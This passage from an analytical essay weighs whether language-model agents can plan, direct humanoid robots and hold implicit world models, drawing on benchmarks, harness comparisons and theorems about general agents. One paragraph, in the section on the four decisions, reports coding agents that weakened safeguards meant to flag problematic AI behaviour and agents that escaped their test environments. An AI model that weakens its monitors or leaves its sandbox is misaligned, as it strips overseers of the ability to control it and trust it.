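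The figures show that a constant, unrecoverable error rate describes these agents poorly. One explanation is that agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. For example, if agents always succeeded at 46% of tasks and always failed at the rest, their success rate wouldn't depend on task length.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

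METR's usual measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. Skilled people did the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes, and then 12 models released from 2019 to 2025 attempted them. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

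where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For the best model of February 2025, $h$ was around 50 minutes. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The time horizon has grown faster since. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace held for the 20 months to October 2026, the horizon would have reached 18 to 27 hours. By contrast, OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of real two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

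The gap is so large because a benchmark task has a clear specification and an automatic check, and real research often has neither. As *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) points out, METR reports lower performance on less structured tasks and cautions that a horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work independently. A specification and a check settle two of the four decisions in advance, what the request means and what counts as success. An agent gets much less done when it has to make those decisions itself.

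Lifland and colleagues also admit that nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one in early 2026, after a new Claude model impressed him. If horizons double every four months, though, a threefold change moves the forecast by only about six months, and the doubling time matters much more.

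### Does this count as planning?

LeCun says that language models can't plan, and in 2024 there was decent evidence for this. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks in a given order. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 98% of the standard problems, far more than ordinary LLMs had. But it solved only 53% when the researchers disguised the puzzle with unrelated words, and only 24% of undisguised problems that needed at least 20 steps. Salman and colleagues write that strong models still struggle to produce executable plans, but they cite earlier studies of this kind, which tested models that are now years out of date.

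An agent that finishes a day's programming has to choose subgoals, put them in order and change them when something breaks. In the everyday sense that is planning. LeCun means something stricter, a search through *predicted* outcomes for one that meets an objective, and a coding agent can avoid much of that work. It doesn't need to predict whether a change will break the program, because it can make the change, run the tests and undo it. The search takes place in the real program. (Whether the model also predicts consequences internally is a separate question.)

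The agent also gets a lot of help from the program around the language model, usually called the harness. It routes the model's requests to tools, stores its notes, retries failed steps and can end a task that stalls. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover.

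Constantin's title goes too far, since the same model made the moves both times and no harness would score anything without a model. But critics are right that "the language model did it" is shorthand. If a program written by people keeps track of the state of the game and prompts the model to check its work, some of what looks like the model's planning is the programmers' work. A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. Salman and colleagues compared two complete agents, the elaborate OpenClaw and the much smaller NanoBot, on 100 prompts. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In more detailed tests, OpenClaw typically took about three times as long.

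Because LeCun now exempts coding and mathematics, most of this record counts only against his broader Davos forecast. But the exemption doesn't clearly cover monitoring a training run for problems, the kind of work where OpenAI's agents did best. That work involves an uncertain process that unfolds over days, and it isn't mainly symbol manipulation.

### Ten tasks for a humanoid

A robot can't undo a broken glass, so physical work is a harder test of LeCun's claim. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the ten tasks:

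| Task | Goal | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Toy piano | Play a given melody | The last keys pressed match it |
| Chess | Play Black's mate in one | The mating position is on the board and the hand is open |
| Abacus | Add a number to the one shown | The abacus shows the sum |
| Box to shelf | Carry a box from a table to a shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, hands away |
| Dishwasher | Put a dish from the table into the rack | The dish rests in the rack, hands away |
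| Laundry | Move all the laundry from a chair to the washing machine | Every piece is in the drum |
| Conveyor | Fit a part onto a cart that the conveyor brings | The part is fully seated and the hand is open |
| Pour-over | Pour water through a coffee dripper | At least 150 ml goes through, with at most 5% spilled |
| Water plants | Water every pot with a kettle | Each pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
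| Navigation | Walk to a goal | The robot arrives without moving a package |

Each model controlled the robot by writing and running code in a coding-agent harness. It first had five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene. Only the notes, code and reusable skills it saved to files carried over. It then faced ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each time from a copy of those files. Practice in a simulator restores some of the advantage the model has in software, because it can fail without breaking anything.

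GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with full success in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Every model completed every navigation episode. Astra also succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode, but in only 21 of the 60 episodes on the other six tasks.

The models did worst on household chores. Across all the models, the robot got a dish into the rack in 5 of 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the machine. LeCun's dinner-table example holds up well on this test, since the best language models almost always failed at these chores but could find a checkmate and play it on a physical board.

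The test mostly measures execution. The instruction "Put the dish from the table into the dishwasher rack" needs almost no interpretation, and the testers had already written the goal and defined success. The model had to get a three-fingered hand to hold a plate. A language model can direct a robot without executing the movements, as Google DeepMind's and Figure's robots show. The low scores are therefore evidence against using a language model instead of a VLA, but much weaker evidence on whether a language model should direct one.

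### Understanding a pot and lifting it

RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, better separates understanding a task from physically carrying it out. It compared four general-purpose models with policies trained specially for robots. According to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the general models did far better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon on manipulation tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

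In one episode, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers added a hint to use the handles, the robot lifted the pot with both hands. This failure supports LeCun's view more than the dishwasher example does, because the hands were capable of the movement and the model had chosen a bad subgoal for lack of some common sense about pots. But a one-sentence hint was enough to fix it, which suggests that the model could use the knowledge once someone pointed to it.

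The RoboColiseum testers also removed parts of the harness. Without a record of its earlier actions, Astra solved two of four block-placing layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept trying the same placement. When the testers removed feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 minutes, already far too slow for a kitchen, to 58.3 minutes.

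GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboLab, where it beat Nvidia's Cosmos 3, are more encouraging for language models. Huxiu reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time with support from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3% of the time when it controlled the robot directly. Unlike Cosmos 3, it did almost as well with vague instructions as with standard ones. The general model has a large advantage in the first of the four decisions, working out what someone wants.

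A model's results depend heavily on the controls it is given. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. When Astra worked from camera images and controlled the movements, it picked the right object in 90% of trials on the harder test, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it had to choose ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test. Losing access to the images reduced the model's performance more than the harder task did, which fits LeCun's view that text alone leaves out too much.

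*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removed the VLA between a humanoid's language model and its motor skills to test whether the robot still needed it. Astra receives images from the robot's camera, remembers where it has seen things, and calls reliable skills for walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. This resembles SayCan from 2022, with a far better language model, a spatial memory, and feedback after each skill.

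A user asked the robot to gather the coffee bags and throw away the cartons of milk and orange juice that had gone bad, in a kitchen it had never been in or been trained for. In another demonstration, the user asked the robot to get some medicine they had forgotten. The medicine was out of sight, so the robot used stored images to find it. These are selected demonstrations without success rates, but they come much closer to testing goal-setting than putting a named dish in a named rack does.

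### Who makes the four decisions

| Decision | OpenAI's research agents | Humanoid test | HomeBody |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the request means | LLM, with corrections from the researcher | LLM, but the wording leaves little open | LLM |
| Which subgoals | LLM within a task, people across a project | LLM | LLM, limited by the skill library |
| What counts as success | LLM while working, researcher on delivery | Testers' fixed checks, though the LLM has to judge its own progress | LLM, using feedback from each skill |
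| When to stop or refuse | LLM, researcher or outside limits | LLM, within the limits of the episode | LLM or user |

OpenAI's column is the least clear-cut. The company says that people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and make the final call on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. A group of people is still the executive core of a whole research programme, although the language model usually fills that role within a single task.

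OpenAI also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That share is weak evidence of who made the important choices, because an instruction like "Drop this approach and try the other dataset" takes eight words, while carrying it out may take thousands of lines of code.

Language models are most likely to lose the decision about when to stop or refuse. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report from OpenAI, in which two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. It also reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, and wants a court to order safeguards. If regulators or developers respond by moving the decision to stop or refuse into separate software, the language model would still make the other three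 decisions, which is a majority under the first section's test.

### What success in software implies for robots

Some of language models' ability clearly carries over to robotics. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that OpenAI presented Astra as a model for using computers, but that its skill at 3D modelling made people wonder whether it could control robots. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was surprisingly good. Painting suits a language model because the arm can move slowly and the model can look at each attempt before starting the next.

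A dishwasher leaves less room for error, because the plate may slip between camera images and the hand hides the part of the plate that matters. Huxiu lists delay, cost, precision and two-arm coordination among Astra's remaining weaknesses, and adds that the model may fail to detect that the scene has drifted from its predictions. That last weakness, which faster chips won't necessarily fix, worries me more than the others in a component meant to direct a robot, because an agent that misses such a change can't judge whether it has succeeded or when to stop.

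*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots as tools, treats delay and reliability as real limits that developers will probably overcome. It also notes that these agents grew out of language models but now work with other kinds of data. If developers overcome the limits by training the agents on far more video and robot experience, LeCun could fairly say that text was never enough. But for his view to hold, a separate planner would also have to take over the decisions. So far, the best remedy for a language model that controls a robot's movements poorly is to give it a pretrained controller to direct.

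## Whether language-model agents already contain world models

The forecasts mostly treat a language model and a world model as separate components, either of which could direct an agent. LeCun's argument depends on this separation, because he says a language model can't predict the consequences of its actions. Zidan and colleagues add in their survey that language models generally lack a persistent representation of the state of the world. But a network can learn to predict consequences without anyone building a separate part for it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, any sufficiently capable agent must have learned to make such predictions.

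### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the true probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and the agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

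Each goal consists of conditions that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can chain conditions ("go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher") or offer alternatives ("repair the machine, or find an engineer"). A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of conditions in its longest chain.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must satisfy

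$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\, P_{\text{best}}$$

where $P_{\text{best}}$ is the best chance that any agent could have, and $\delta$ is the permitted regret. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues put no conditions on how developers build or train the agent. The proof in fact uses only $n$ of the possible goals, though the agent has to do well on all of those.

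### How a choice between goals reveals a prediction

Suppose a robot's grip on a plate holds 70% of the time, and an observer wants to recover that figure from the robot's behaviour alone. The observer offers the robot two goals. It can turn left and then try the grip ten times, succeeding if *at most* $r$ attempts hold, or turn right and do the same, succeeding if *more than* $r$ hold. The robot must use the same grip every time, so it can't influence the count and can only pick the likelier goal with its first move.

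With $r = 6$, the robot should turn right, because the chance that more than six grips will hold is 65%. With $r = 7$, it should turn left, because the chance that at most seven will hold is 62%. An observer who sees the robot switch between six and seven can conclude that the grip holds between about 65% and 74% of the time. More attempts would narrow the range. The robot never has to state a probability, but it can't choose well for every $r$ unless its policy somehow encodes one.

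An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a true probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a regret of 0.1, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075, so the recovered estimate lies between 0.425 and 0.575. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one ($\delta = 0.9$) gives the same bound if it maintains that rate at a depth of 901. Long goals therefore require accurate predictions even from an agent that usually fails.

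The bound is much less useful for rare events. If a movement breaks a glass 1% of the time, the same depth and regret allow an error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent's policy might imply that the glass never breaks. A robot could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence and still miss the kind of danger that LeCun's guardrails are meant to catch.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only goals their next action must achieve. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It should choose a grip that holds 70% of the time over one that holds 40% of the time, just as it should if the figures were 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even rough probabilities from such an agent's choices. Most of the work that people give to agents, such as booking a trip or fixing a bug, takes many dependent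 steps, so this exception doesn't cover it.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which also do better at some goals than others, but the test world was tiny and the agents were not language models.

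### Where real agents break the assumptions

An agent working in a kitchen or an inbox cannot get from every state to every other, because it cannot unbreak a glass or unsend an email. Websites change their rules without notice. Browser agents see one page at a time, and language models usually choose their words partly at random.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of these obstacles. The theorem still holds for agents that act partly at random, as long as the permitted regret is below one half. An agent with a regret of one half could always choose between the two goals by coin toss and reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, but the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only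 to what the agent observes, the theorem fails. Cifuentes adds that it might also fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, because the proof lets them wander at random with no time limit.

This matters for goal-setting because people often care about the true state. A user wants the refund to have gone through, and a page with the word "Success" is only evidence that it did. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* instead shows that a good enough agent must encode predictions of what it will *observe*, provided that someone can keep returning it to roughly the same situation. Developers can do this when the agent works on a copy of a website, but not when it works in a household.

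The assumption of competence is harder to check. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks can't be converted into a regret, because nobody knows how often the best possible agent would have succeeded. They are also averages, while the theorem needs a minimum that holds for every goal in the set. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can meet such a minimum for all goals of unlimited depth. The proof covers only agents that act on the present state alone, so it doesn't strictly apply to a language model with a long record of its work.

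They instead examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a single transition, such as unlocking a door with a key, its policy must contain an accurate prediction for that transition, even if it predicts others poorly. This gives a tighter bound. At a depth of 100 in their experiment, the maximum error was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem.

In a maze with 625 states, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when those steps used transitions that had passed the test. It often got stuck in loops when a similar task with a pen and paper relied on transitions that had failed. Because the agent planned with an explicit world model, the result shows that the test can find the reliable parts of a model. It does not show that an agent without a world model will form one. The test also requires good prior knowledge of the true probabilities.

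This piecemeal version seems the more plausible description of a language-model agent, which might predict the effects of editing a file very well but be very bad at predicting how a wet plate will behave.

### Training language models to predict consequences

Engineers have also deliberately tried to make language models predict the consequences of actions. An early example is WebDreamer, a web agent that Yu Gu and colleagues described in 2025. It uses a language model to simulate how a website will respond, so that it can plan before acting. This is LeCun's approach of predicting outcomes and then choosing, with a language model as the world model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, say such systems improve deliberation, but point out that the simulations take extra computation and may not match the policy that uses them.

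Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, moved the prediction into training. When a language model learns by trial and error, each step produces an action and then a new observation, such as the text of the next web page. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the reward and ignores what the observation could teach about the action's effects. Their method, PaW, also trains the same network to predict that observation:

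$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{\bar{R}}{R_{\max}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual training loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}$ is the prediction error, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over the current batch of attempts at the same task and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. When the agent earns a quarter of the possible reward, the prediction error has a weight of 0.75, and this weight falls to zero as the agent masters the task. PaW concentrates on steps where the agent was unsure what to do and gives less weight to text that nobody could predict, such as product codes.

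The researchers tested it on two small Qwen2.5 models with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and GIGPO. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Model and method | ALFWorld success, without and with PaW | WebShop success, without and with PaW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 70.0% → 77.9% | 60.6% → 68.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GIGPO | 87.6% → 90.4% | 66.2% → 75.3% |
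| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% → 80.6% | 66.5% → 70.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, GIGPO | 90.8% → 91.8% | 73.8% → 76.7% |

Training the agent to predict helped every time, so it had not learned everything useful from reward alone. The larger model gained less in all four comparisons. It may already have learned more of the environment's rules on its own, as the theorem would suggest, or it may have had less room to improve. After training, the agent chooses its actions as before, without simulating anything.

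This kind of training needs no second network. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that conditional prediction can unify the policy and the world model. A model acts as a policy when it predicts the next action from the history, and as a world model when it predicts the next observation from the history and an action.

Zhang and colleagues wanted their agent to keep looking ahead after training, so before acting, their two-billion-parameter model writes a short forecast of how its plan will unfold and estimates its chance of success as a percentage. They found that a model can easily learn to write convincing forecasts with no predictive value, a failure they call the "format-capability gap".

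Their remedy starts earlier in training. They took a collection of agent recordings, 200 billion tokens in its original form, and inserted summaries of what happened later in each recording. The model thus practised forecasting at scale before it learned the forecast format. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded forecasts whose key points came true and confidence that matched the results. The reward for confidence is

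$$R = I - (q - I)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $I$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, the model earns 0.96 when it is right and loses 0.64 when it is wrong. At 50%, it earns 0.75 or loses 0.25, so bluffing is expensive.

On seven sets of search questions, teaching the format to a model without the special early training lowered its average score from 38.2 to 37.4. After the early training, the format raised the score from 39.9 to 41.8. The complete method reached 50.6, compared with 48.4 for the strongest rival that used ordinary early training. On competition mathematics, the complete method averaged 29.5%, compared with 28.6%.

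These gains are modest, and neither kind of task involves much of an external world for the model to predict. A search agent can't break anything, and in mathematics the model mostly forecasts its own reasoning. But the method puts a rough version of LeCun's planner inside a language model, since the same network proposes a plan, predicts how it will go and estimates whether it will work.

### When agents lose track of the world

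Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, provide the clearest evidence on the other side. Their three simulated tasks were moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a way through locked doors, and running software tools in the right order. At each step, one call to a language model chose an action and another updated a written record of the world. A third checked the action but couldn't stop it. The simulator tracked the true state, so the researchers could compare the record with it at every step.

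The experiments varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on. The main grid had 16 combinations, with 100 attempts at each and up to 40 steps per attempt. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five things to track and never with 20 or more. A finer scan put the breaking point at about 14 things.

Among failed attempts near the breaking point, the agent's record of the world became unreliable before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, typically two steps earlier. The invalid action came first in at most 3%. When Claude Haiku moved objects, its record was 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action and 39% accurate when that action came. The agent's choices were often reasonable given its outdated record.

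Song and Cai compare the sudden drop in success to water boiling, and argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a gentler decline. This argument is weaker than their evidence on the order of failures, because a build-up of ordinary errors can also produce a sudden drop. If a bigger puzzle raises the error rate per step from 1% to 5%, the chance of 40 correct steps falls from 67% to 13%. They also chose the object-moving task for their main tests partly because pilot runs had shown a large drop in success.

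The study provides little evidence about the best current models. Its breaking points were about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama-3 70B, all of which are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o mini also outlasted the larger GPT-4o, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that stronger models break down later. However, Song and Cai list *The Illusion of Thinking*, seqBench and WMF-AM among earlier studies by other researchers that report a similar collapse.

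More realistic tasks show the same weakness, though less clearly. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, cite TRIP-Bench, where a task can involve 15 user messages and more than 150 tool calls. Agents succeeded at no more than half of the easy tasks and under 10% of those in the hardest groups. These total scores don't show whether poor memory or poor planning caused the failures. Upreti and colleagues therefore propose changing one thing at a time, for instance adding a fact that contradicts an earlier one and checking whether the agent notices.

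These failures don't contradict the theorem, because they concern a different kind of knowledge. Richens and colleagues ask whether an agent can predict what an action will do from a given state, and they assume that the agent always sees that state. Song and Cai test whether an agent knows what state it is in. An agent can know that a key opens a door and still forget where it put the key. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence against LeCun's complaint about consequences than against Zidan and colleagues' complaint about persistent state.

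Fixing a bad record of the state may not require a new architecture, because a program can store the state outside the language model. A coding agent can also reread a file whenever it is unsure. Checking is harder for a robot, which has to walk over to a closed cupboard and open it to see inside. Upreti and colleagues warn that even a good memory store is of little use if the agent fails to reconcile new information with what is already stored.

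### What the theorem means for the forecasts

If the theorem applies even approximately, a language-model agent that handles long tasks well already has a world model, as Richens and colleagues define the term. The lack of a separate module labelled "world model" would then not be evidence that the agent can't predict consequences. This would weaken LeCun's argument that LLMs can't keep directing agents because they lack this ability.

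The theorem doesn't refute LeCun's design, because it shows that a policy contains the information but, as Richens and colleagues note, not that the agent uses it to plan. LeCun's guardrails need predictions that engineers can inspect before the robot moves. Either-or questions could in principle extract those predictions, but a world with 20 states and five actions has up to 2,000 probabilities to recover, and a kitchen has far too many to list. Richens and colleagues consider their result a reason to build explicit world models, and cite LeCun's 2022 paper as one example. They argue that if an agent has to learn a world model anyway, developers may as well tackle the problem directly.

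The switch-off check from the first section also doesn't work for an implicit world model, since nobody can turn it off without turning off the agent. A forecast that "world models will replace language models" is hard to judge if the same network is both, but the four decisions are easier to observe.

The theorem can't settle which kind of system will make those decisions, because it applies to any agent that performs well enough. A JEPA planner that met the conditions would contain a world model for the same reason a language model would. Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older problems, planning, which works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal, so the observer has to know what the agent was trying to do, whichever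 kind of agent it is.

Two robots could therefore make identical, accurate predictions about a dinner table and still treat the vase of flowers on it differently. A robot with the goal "nothing is left on the table" will remove the vase, while one with the goal "no dishes are left on the table" will leave it. The person who said "clear the table" wanted one of those results, and a robot can't determine which from predictions about plates, glasses or vases.
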